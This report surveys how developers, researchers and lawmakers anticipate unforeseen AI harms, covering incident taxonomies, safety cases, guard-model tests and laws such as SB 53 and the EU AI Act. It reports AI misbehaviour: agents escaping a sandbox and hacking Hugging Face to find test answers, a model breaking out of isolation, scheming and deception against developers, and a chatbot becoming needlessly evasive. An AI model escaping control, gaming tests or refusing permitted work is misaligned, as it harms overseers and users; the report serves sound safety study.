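Developers wrote mostly about faults in the model itself and rarely about people who would use it to cheat others. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. Their conclusion about malicious use is fair for the developers, but the researchers' share of 17 per cent is not far below the 22 per cent in the incidents. A low share also indicates little attention rather than a missing category, because if a framework mentions fraud even once, its writers foresaw fraud, even if they mentioned 30 other risks.

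The comparison couldn't have revealed a missing category, because the language model had to fit each incident into a category from the researchers' own taxonomy. A harm the researchers had never imagined would have ended up under the nearest heading. Their greater concern with socioeconomic harm may still be justified, because the database captures few slow harms.

Many of the developers' warnings would also have been hard to turn into a criterion. About 85 per cent of the 64,116 model cards with a risk section had nothing substantive in it, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. One card for a video generator listed the risk as "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political deception or sexual abuse, and each would need a different test.

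Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, give a better idea of what theory misses. They classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. They first tested taxonomies of harm to people in general on a sample of the incidents. The broad categories largely fit, but some incidents could not be assigned to any of the narrower types without leaving out something important, so they added types, mainly for the sexualisation of children, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependence on a chatbot.

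The added categories of sexualisation and sexual exploitation together account for 447 incidents, more than a third of those in which the researchers could identify a harm to an individual child. A company working from the general taxonomies would have had a heading for these cases, such as harm to dignity, but might not have written a test for any of them.

The same study also found the opposite mismatch, with no incidents for fourteen of its types of individual harm, including "anxiety / distress". That gap may come from the coding, since coders could assign each incident only one type of individual harm and "emotional distress" did have entries. The coding was also somewhat subjective. Two coders' agreement on the harm categories was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which by the usual convention supports only tentative conclusions.

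Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, found a smaller gap. She drew up six categories from five guides by psychologists and child safety groups, then searched two incident databases for harms missing from the guides. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted her categories. This was an easier test than that of Jiao and colleagues because the categories were broad, and one was "harmful content". But the guides were also written by people who know about children, which may have helped. Together the two studies suggest that experts on the people affected can anticipate the main kinds of harm, and that general taxonomies tend to be too coarse to capture the details.

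Some of those details can come from the first step of STPA. Jiao and colleagues describe a case in which pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no check on its users' wellbeing would have protected them. An analyst who listed everyone the app affected, not only its users, would have had to consider the people in the photographs, even without knowing of the incident.

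### Safety cases

A developer who has derived criteria and tested a system against them still has to show that the criteria and tests are enough. In several industries, developers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

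The pharmacy's safety case might open with the claim that the agent will not cause a customer to receive a medicine that conflicts with a reported allergy. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that no merge removes an allergy and that the agent resolves or reports every duplicate within a day. Each narrower claim would need evidence, such as the results of the 10,000 test merges, and an explanation of why that evidence supports the claim.

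Feakins and colleagues criticise the safety cases AI researchers have proposed so far for concentrating on the moment of release. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, so the developer can act on a hazard while the design is still easy to change. The pharmacy, for example, could let the agent propose merges but not carry them out.

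A safety case is unclear if it doesn't define the loss it is meant to rule out. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the document or justify leaving out less severe harms. Elsewhere the company had described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and said that society should decide what counts.

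The reviewers could not assess the argument without a threshold, so they set their own at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Another reviewer could have chosen $100 million and reached a different verdict on the same evidence. The reviewers' definition counts only money, deaths and casualties, so if a model exposed an entire country's medical records, the harm would count as severe only if someone could value it at more than $1 billion. If a safety case listed the kinds of loss it covers, readers could at least see such an omission.

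### Why no list of hazards is certifiably complete

STPA does let reviewers check for omissions. It lists four ways a command can be unsafe, so if the pharmacy's diagram contains 25 commands, a reviewer can see whether the analysts considered all 100 combinations. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of the method's last step, partly so that reviewers can also find gaps in the scenarios.

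But a full table covers only the commands and losses that the analysts put into it. If nobody had thought of privacy, the team could have filled in all 100 boxes without mentioning it. The table also omits everything outside the diagram, including the tools that the analysts use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a class of AI tools that help people carry out STPA. It found hazards that an ordinary analysis would miss, such as a tool emailing its report before its errors are resolved. The pharmacy could add such a tool to its diagram, but someone would then have to check the enlarged diagram.

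Certifying that a list of hazards is complete would require comparing it with a list of every hazard, and anyone who had that list would not need the method. Adding "any other harm" makes a list trivially complete but gives a tester nothing to test. New hazards can also appear after the analysis. For example, the pharmacy might connect the agent to a delivery service next year, which would give the agent new commands and affect people who are not customers.

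A company can estimate how many hazards it has missed if two teams search separately. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) studied how effective hazard identification was on a British defence project in which two suppliers were competing for the same contract. Such a project could use a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain.

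This estimate works only if the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams that trained on the same incident reports will tend to think of the same hazards. If 28 hazards were on both lists instead of 20, the estimated total would be about 43, and the teams would have found 42 of them. They would conclude that they had missed only one hazard, but both might have missed every harm that the reports left out.

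## Whether AI models recognise harms outside their training categories

If the people who write the rules all overlook a harm, the software they deploy might still recognise it. Many companies put a guard model in front of a chatbot. This classifier labels each request, and sometimes each answer, as safe or unsafe. Anyone can read the guardrail rules that AIR's agents write after an incident, but a guard model learns from labelled examples, so its developers have to test it to find out which harms it covers.

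### Removing a category on purpose

Suppose the speech company trains a guard model on harmless scripts and on harmful ones from its three categories, fraud, election deception and swatting. It then trains a second copy the same way but without any swatting scripts, which makes swatting a held-out category. It tests both copies on swatting scripts that neither has seen. If the second copy flags nearly as many as the first, something it learned from the other two categories carries over to swatting, whereas flagging far fewer would mean it needed swatting examples to do as well.

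The company also has to test harmless scripts that resemble the held-out harm, such as a radio play in which a character rings the police, to check for over-blocking (flagging or refusing harmless requests).

Most studies report the F1 score, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for RiskNet, here on a scale from 0 to 100. It depends on recall (*R*), the share of harmful scripts that the guard flags, and precision (*P*), the share of flagged scripts that really are harmful:

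F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the company tests 100 harmful and 100 harmless scripts. A guard that flags 80 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones has a recall of 80, a precision of 80 and an F1 score of 80. A guard that flags all 200 has a recall of 100, a precision of 50 and an F1 score of 67. An F1 score in the sixties can therefore come from a guard that cannot tell harmful scripts from harmless ones.

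### A guard trained without four topics

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran this kind of test on LEG, a small guard model that labels a prompt and marks the words that made it unsafe. They used WildGuardMix, a public collection that gives each unsafe prompt a topic. They removed every training prompt on four randomly chosen topics and compared the resulting guard with one trained on the whole collection. The table gives F1 scores for each removed topic.

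| Topic | Labelling the prompt: full training | Topic removed | Marking the words: full training | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 40.4 |

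The guard's score for violence rose slightly after violent prompts were removed from the training data, so a difference of about one point is probably noise. If so, the guard labelled prompts on three of the four topics equally well with or without training examples on those topics.

The guard's F1 score on copyright fell by 25 points when that topic was left out of its training. Islam and Surdeanu call the remaining score reasonable for an unseen topic, but the guard may be missing far more harmful prompts. If all the test prompts on a topic are harmful, false alarms are impossible and the F1 score depends only on recall. In that case, the guard caught about 77 per cent of the copyright prompts with full training and only 45 per cent without it.

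The most likely explanation is that related examples stayed in the training data. WildGuardMix has a second misinformation topic, for false information that causes material harm, and the researchers did not remove it. Prompts about cyberattacks probably helped models recognise fraud, and hateful language probably helped them recognise violence. A single prompt can also cover several topics. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled prompts and conversations from nine collections, including WildGuardMix, and found that 35 per cent of the unsafe ones belonged to more than one category. Deleting everything labelled "violence" therefore probably leaves a good deal of violent content under other labels.

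Copyright has no such closely related category. A request for the full text of a recent novel contains no threatening words and looks just like a request for a novel from 1850. One is a violation because of who owns the book, and that information isn't in the prompt. The care home's script is similar, because a message that someone is on his way home is harmful only if he is dead and the listener will wait for him. A guard model given only the script would probably allow it, however many other harms it had been trained to recognise.

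Changing the source of the prompts lowered scores more than removing most of the topics did. A LEG model of the same size, trained on all of WildGuardMix, scored 86.9 on WildGuardMix's test prompts but 55.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Some of this drop may come from differences in what the two datasets count as unsafe. Mo and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained guards on seven collections and tested them on two others. One guard's F1 score for detecting unsafe content fell from 91 to 37.

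Islam and Surdeanu measured over-blocking with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). LEG trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of them, and a larger version 1.6 per cent. When the same two models were trained on AEGIS 2.0 instead, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent, so training data mattered more than model size. Islam and Surdeanu ran this check only on guards with complete training data, so it is unclear whether the scores of the guard trained without the four topics held up partly because it flagged more of everything.

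### Gaps that nobody made on purpose

Guard models in ordinary use already lack some categories, because each developer trains on its own list. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 400 risk categories. They took the categories from over 150 published policies, including laws, social network rules and professional codes. They then used language models to write prompts that broke each rule and similar prompts that obeyed it.

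The guards did much worse here than LEG did on its held-out topics. On Instagram's rules, their average F1 score was 71.5 for hate speech but 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. LlamaGuard 4, a guard from Meta, scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on the EU's AI Act. These gaps are harder to interpret than results on a held-out category because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what each guard was trained on. A guard's developers may also have decided that some of this material was acceptable.

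Scores from successive versions of LlamaGuard suggest that a guard needs more than general knowledge of a harm to recognise it. The language model underneath the first version had almost certainly been trained on a great deal of text about misinformation, yet the guard scored 4.5 on Instagram's misinformation category. The fourth version scored 69.2. The score for hate speech, a category that guards have long covered, rose to 77.7 in the third version and fell to 73.4 in the fourth.

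A higher score does not always mean better recognition. Kang and colleagues conclude that small guard models sometimes beat large ones, citing the smallest LlamaGuard 3, which scored 50.4 on the AI Act against 37.0 for a version eight times its size. But the small model's recall and F1 score were both close to 50 in every domain, which is about what random guessing would achieve, since half the prompts were harmful.

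Across the social media rules, the 19 guards averaged 47.9 per cent recall and 70.1 per cent precision. At those rates, a guard given 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts would miss about 52 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 20 of the harmless ones. It would over-block less in everyday use, because the harmless test prompts were deliberately difficult.

### Recognising that a harm is not on the list

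Some guard models receive a list of harm categories in their instructions and have to pick one for each harmful item. Researchers can hold out a category by deleting it from the list. The guard may still flag an item from that category as harmful, but it should also report that no listed category fits.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a guard model to recognise harms in text and images even when the right category was missing from its list. They sorted about 87,000 items into 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones, and randomly deleted some categories from the list for each training item. They used reinforcement learning, in which software scores each answer and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a harmful item, ProGuard scored half a point for correctly judging whether the right category was still on the list. It could score up to another half point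 for choosing that category or, if it was missing, for suggesting a suitable name.

Software scored each suggested name by how close its meaning was to synonyms the researchers had written, such as "illicit financial activity" for financial crime. When human experts compared pairs of suggested names, they agreed with the software's ranking more than 80 per cent of the time.

For the final test, Yu and colleagues deleted half the categories from each of several taxonomies. They compared two sizes of ProGuard with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first column below shows the average F1 score for telling harmful text prompts from harmless ones with no categories deleted. The other two show simple averages of the published scores on seven test sets with half the categories deleted.

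| Model | Detects harm | Reports that no category fits | Names the missing category (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard, larger | 90.0 | 62.3 | 21.4 |
| ProGuard, smaller | 88.5 | 49.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.0 | 43.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 26.4 | 13.0 |

All four are about equally good at detecting harm. The general models did badly in the second column because they tended to force harmful items into one of the remaining categories. If financial crime is missing from the list, for example, a model might file a pyramid scheme under misinformation. The item still gets blocked, but a company that reads only the totals will think it has a misinformation problem and won't learn that its list is missing a category.

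If about half the harmful items belonged to deleted categories, a model that always answered that nothing fitted would score about 67, for the same reason as the guard that flagged all 200 scripts. ProGuard's 62.3 is lower than that, although it narrowly beat 67 on two of the seven test sets. With a complete list, ProGuard chose the right category for 77 per cent of the harmful text in its own test set, so it had not simply learned to reject every list. But its advantage over the general models may come largely from answering more often that nothing fits.

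The test also held nothing out of ProGuard's training data. ProGuard had seen examples from every category in its own taxonomy and had earned points for naming them. Of the four outside taxonomies, only OpenAI's came with a test collection not among ProGuard's listed training sources. On that collection, ProGuard scored higher than Gemini at reporting that no category fitted (67.9 against 27.5), but lower at naming the missing category (29.1 against 36.5). Both general models are small by current standards, so newer ones may do better on both tasks.

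Mo and colleagues also found that guard models were better at detecting harmful content than at categorising it. They gave existing models a new taxonomy of 15 categories without retraining them. LlamaGuard 3 scored 70 for distinguishing unsafe from safe content but only 14 for choosing the right categories, partly because it had learned a different set of labels. After training on the new taxonomy, it scored 90 for detection and 70 for categorisation.

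A system can block a harmful conversation without identifying the type of harm. It has to identify the type when the right response depends on it, such as offering support to someone who writes about suicide but refusing a request for malware. Mo and colleagues propose a system that sends each conversation to specialist guards, so that developers can add a guard for a new threat without retraining the others. But developers have to train the new guard on examples of the threat, so someone must recognise the threat first.

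### One general principle or a detailed list

Developers can also give a model a written principle instead of categories. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how general that principle can be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they compared rules about particular faults with the instruction to do what is best for humanity. They worked at Anthropic, which had developed constitutional AI, a way to train a model on another model's judgements instead of people's.

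A language model writes two answers to a question. A second model reads a principle and picks the better answer. A third model, called the preference model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. Developers can then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well.

The detailed version had four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The general version had nine statements, including one about which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions each. Each question had one answer that showed a worrying trait and another that did not. They counted how often each model scored the harmless answer higher.

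The largest general model, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), nearly matched the detailed one on several traits but was somewhat worse on average. It did worst on the trait of insisting on its own identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. They also tried models with 6.4, 13, 22 and 52 billion parameters, but the general principle appeared to work on these traits only at 175 billion. Today's leading models are far more capable, so size is probably no longer the obstacle.

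This comparison only partly separated a general principle from a list. Several of the nine statements are about whether an AI puts humanity before its own interests, which is close to describing power-seeking and self-preservation. The training questions were also developed from the same five traits.

Two other results are closer to a held-out test. The detailed preference model, which was trained only on the five traits, also gave lower scores to expressions of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, with accuracy the researchers considered acceptable. The general preference model was better at choosing the less harmful of two ordinary chatbot answers than a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The general model's principles didn't mention insults, crime or dangerous advice, and none of its training examples were chosen to teach it about them.

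Kundu and colleagues then used the general preference model to train a chatbot. Without human feedback on helpfulness, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it answered that it was not designed to give advice on complex ethical questions and recommended consulting human experts.

Whether that counted as safe depended on the measure. Raters comparing pairs of answers had instructions to mark down evasion when both answers were harmless, and they came to rate this chatbot below one trained on more conventional principles. On a separate scale that rated only how harmful a conversation was, it was the safest of the three chatbots tested. A study that used only the harmfulness scale would have recorded over-blocking as an improvement. Adding human judgements of helpfulness to the training fixed most of the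 problem, and the resulting chatbot was about as helpful as the conventional one and nearly as harmless.

### Guards built from a written policy

More recent work applies written principles to guard models. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn from examples that a language model generates from a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes guards of this kind that anyone can download. Their policy has 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote harmful prompts and matching harmless ones with the same subject and vocabulary but a different purpose. For instance, a question about breaking into a neighbour's wireless network might be paired with one about checking whether a neighbour is using yours.

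This removes one obstacle for unrecorded categories, because a team that can describe a harm can generate training examples of it even if it has never happened. But the team still has to think of the harm first. Even 2,940 subcategories are a list of specific harms rather than a general condition that could cover harms no one listed.

In the company's own tests on seven public benchmarks, the smaller guard on average missed 9.5 per cent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones, while the larger guard wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent. At that rate, a chatbot that received a million harmless messages a day would block 35,000 of them, although everyday messages are mostly easier to judge than those in a benchmark. The benchmarks mostly cover familiar subjects such as toxic language and requests for dangerous help, so these figures do not show how well the guards recognise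 new kinds of harm.

Another approach is to leave the policy out of training and supply it to the guard each time it checks a message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the research model DynaGuard work this way. An operator who thinks of a new harm can add a paragraph to the policy without collecting examples or retraining the guard. If the speech company's staff had thought of residents with dementia, they could have described the product's purpose in the policy and added an instruction to flag messages that imply a dead person is coming back.

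In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an average F1 score of 89.2 on text prompts, about the same as ProGuard. On chatbots' answers, it scored 73.3 and DynaGuard scored 82.4. These scores come from standard benchmarks, which don't test policies with an unfamiliar category, and they don't separate missed harms from over-blocking. They therefore give little indication of how well gpt-oss-safeguard or DynaGuard would apply the new paragraph about dementia.

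They also don't measure what happens when the policy doesn't cover a harm. A guard that follows its policy exactly should allow the case, as the speech company's original rules allowed the care home's script.

### Harms that nobody has described

All of these tests hold out harms that people already know about. Islam and Surdeanu deleted violence from LEG's training examples, but LEG starts from a language model already trained on a large body of ordinary text, which presumably included crime reports, war histories and murder mysteries. The same is true of ProGuard and of the models that Kundu and colleagues used. A guard that flags a held-out category may therefore be recognising a harm described in that earlier training text.

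Kundu and colleagues see a related problem with their general principle, which leaves the model to decide what is good for humanity. They expect its interpretation to reflect the culture, language and period of its training text. If nobody in that text regarded something as harmful, the model is unlikely to recognise it as a harm.

Researchers cannot test a model on a harm that nobody has described, because somebody has to write the test cases and mark the right answers. They could come closer by taking a language model whose training text ended in a known month, training it as a guard, and testing it on a kind of harm that people first described after that month. The harm would then be new to the model.

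Even that test would need care, because older text might describe the same harm under another name and would certainly contain facts from which a model could work it out. For example, nurses wrote about people with dementia waiting for a dead husband long before software could copy his voice. A model that combined those two facts and flagged the recording would have done what the speech company failed to do. That would be much stronger evidence than LEG's score on violence.

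Failures in the existing tests are easier to interpret. Copyright is a familiar harm, and LEG's pretraining text very probably mentioned it many times, yet the guard did much worse at recognising it when copyright examples were removed from its training data. The guard would probably do no better on a harm that no one had written about and that was equally hard to recognise from the wording of a request.

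## General clauses in laws and company frameworks

Legislators also have to write rules for harms that nobody has caused yet. They can use a general clause, which covers unlisted cases by stating a purpose or a condition. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general clause with lists, and a poisoning in 2018 tested both.

### The treaty on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". Such a chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or research, and holds types and quantities that suit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It covers even chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists, such as chlorine. A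 waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that puts chlorine in bombs has made a chemical weapon.

Those lists, called schedules, exist for verification. Governments use them to determine which chemicals to declare, and inspectors use them to determine which sites to visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin.

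In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after using a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility.

No schedule listed the Novichoks at the time, but the general clause covered them because they can kill and the one used in the attack served no permitted purpose. Britain could therefore call the attack a breach of the treaty without waiting for an amendment. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, sent experts and confirmed Britain's identification of the poison within six weeks.

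In November 2019 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichoks to Schedule 1, their first change to its lists of chemicals, which took effect in June 2020. A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It has to declare production above small laboratory amounts, admit inspectors and give notice before sending any to another country. Before the listing, a state could have made a kilogram of a Novichok to test gas masks without any of these checks.

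The general clause had made Novichok weapons illegal before anyone used one in Salisbury. The later listing gave inspectors a routine way to look for them, but neither measure can stop a government from breaking the treaty in secret.

General clauses can also leave hard cases unresolved for years. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and states disagreed about whether that covered such gases. The members did not decide until December 2021, when they voted that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

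### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for high-risk uses to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
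- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is a list, but its item on fundamental rights works like a general clause because it covers breaches of any EU law meant to protect those rights. If hiring software discriminated in a way nobody had described before, the incident would still qualify. The definition doesn't cover near misses, although a breach of rights can occur before anyone suffers a measurable loss.

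*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting for assuming that one system causes one event. Its example is German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement. No single algorithm malfunctioned, and the incident did not occur at a single moment. The word "indirectly" in the Act's definition can cover such cases, so the weakness is mainly in the draft guidelines. But companies deciding what to report will probably read the guidelines more closely than the definition.

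The Act also lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use if it falls within one of those areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. One criterion for judging the risk is whether the use "has already caused harm" or has given rise to "significant concerns" that it will, so the Commission can add a use that hasn't yet caused harm.

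The eight areas are a stricter limit, because the Commission cannot add a use outside them, however strong the evidence. Playing a dead man's voice to his widow in a care home falls into none of them, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to cover it.

A different provision might cover the widow. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability and thereby distort their behaviour in a way "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. The speech company could object that its software only read out a script and exploited nobody. A court might agree, but it could hear the case even if no earlier incident had involved copied voices and dementia.

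The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it defines by their scale and their actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

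Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from the Act's broad types of harm, list the risks that could arise from the model, and examine characteristics such as how fast each one could spread and how hard it would be to reverse. This is similar to the first steps of STPA, which begin with what people want to protect. A company could find a risk this way before any incident. But each company searches for risks in its own model, so it might miss one or have a commercial reason to leave one out, though it can't leave out the four that the Code names.

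### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. All of this has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

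- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold for deaths and damage is a general condition, but the list of conduct narrows it considerably. Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a heart medicine for a year and 200 people die in separate households. The number of deaths exceeds the threshold of 50, but they don't arise from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the list.

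Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
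- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception is the only kind of incident on the list that a developer would have to report before anyone suffered harm. Deception does not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

SB 53 does impose other duties that apply before any harm occurs. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel for these summaries. Both duties use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so developers don't have to look for risks outside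 it.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same two definitions. Under the amendment in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Enforcement will begin in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The amendment replaced a definition that would have covered more near misses. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require death, injury or deception. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, contained nearly the same wording, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

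The two states also differ in how they could add a missing harm. Every year, California's Department of Technology reviews only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law regulates. Starting in 2028, the New York office that receives the reports can recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

### How companies choose which risks to track

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a company's own list of risks can become legally binding. The company can still revise the list, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

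Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, set four tests for adding an outcome to the list:

- It must be plausible, which means that Meta can identify how it would come about and define a scenario that it can simulate.
- It must be catastrophic, with large, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- It must be net new, so that nobody could already achieve it, at that scale or cost, with existing tools other than generative AI.
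- It must be instantaneous or irremediable, so that people either feel its effects immediately or cannot feasibly prevent them once it has happened.

None of the tests requires a past incident. Together they define a category by the conditions an outcome must meet, and Meta used this definition to list a few outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons.

Each test also excludes some cases. The care home's recording fails the second because it affected one resident. A large wave of fraud would fail the third if it was no worse than what telephone fraudsters could already do. Harm that builds up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking, might fail the last if people could still reverse it, although reversing it might be difficult by the time anyone could measure it.

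The plausibility test, like causal models and hazard lists, can cover only harms that someone has thought of.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used similar criteria, with "severe" in place of "catastrophic". It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also required a risk to be measurable, so that OpenAI could build tests for the capabilities behind it. This requirement is practical, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but it may exclude new kinds of harm while people still understand them poorly.

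OpenAI tracked three categories under this version: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put others, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, into a second group for further research, without formal thresholds that would trigger safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also set thresholds for named capabilities, including harmful manipulation and certain kinds of reasoning that could help a model undermine human control.

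The table sorts these provisions by what they list, what general conditions they state and whether they require harm to occur first.

| Provision | What it lists | General condition | Requires harm first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, serious incident | Four outcomes | Breach of any EU law that protects fundamental rights | Yes, counting a breach of rights as harm |
| AI Act, Article 7 | Eight areas of use | Risk at least as great as that of uses already on the list | No, but past harm is evidence |
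| Code of Practice, systemic risks | Four risks | Search for other risks with effects at scale | No |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | Three kinds of conduct | Foreseeable risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | No |
| California and New York, incident reports | Four kinds of event | Deception that increases catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception |
| Meta, 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Four tests | No |
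| OpenAI, 2025 | Three tracked categories | Five tests | No |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts the model cards that Rao and colleagues collected. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part.

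Nobody had told the agents to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Common Dreams.

The attack was unprecedented in some respects, but Hugging Face wrote that it matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had broken out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and had then found a way onto the wider internet, which he had not asked it to do. California's legislators had also identified this category of harm before the incident, since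 the opening findings of SB 53 mention both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

SB 53 nevertheless does not seem to have required a report. According to Mission Local, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could have applied.

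Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each element of that provision. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking skills on set problems, not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

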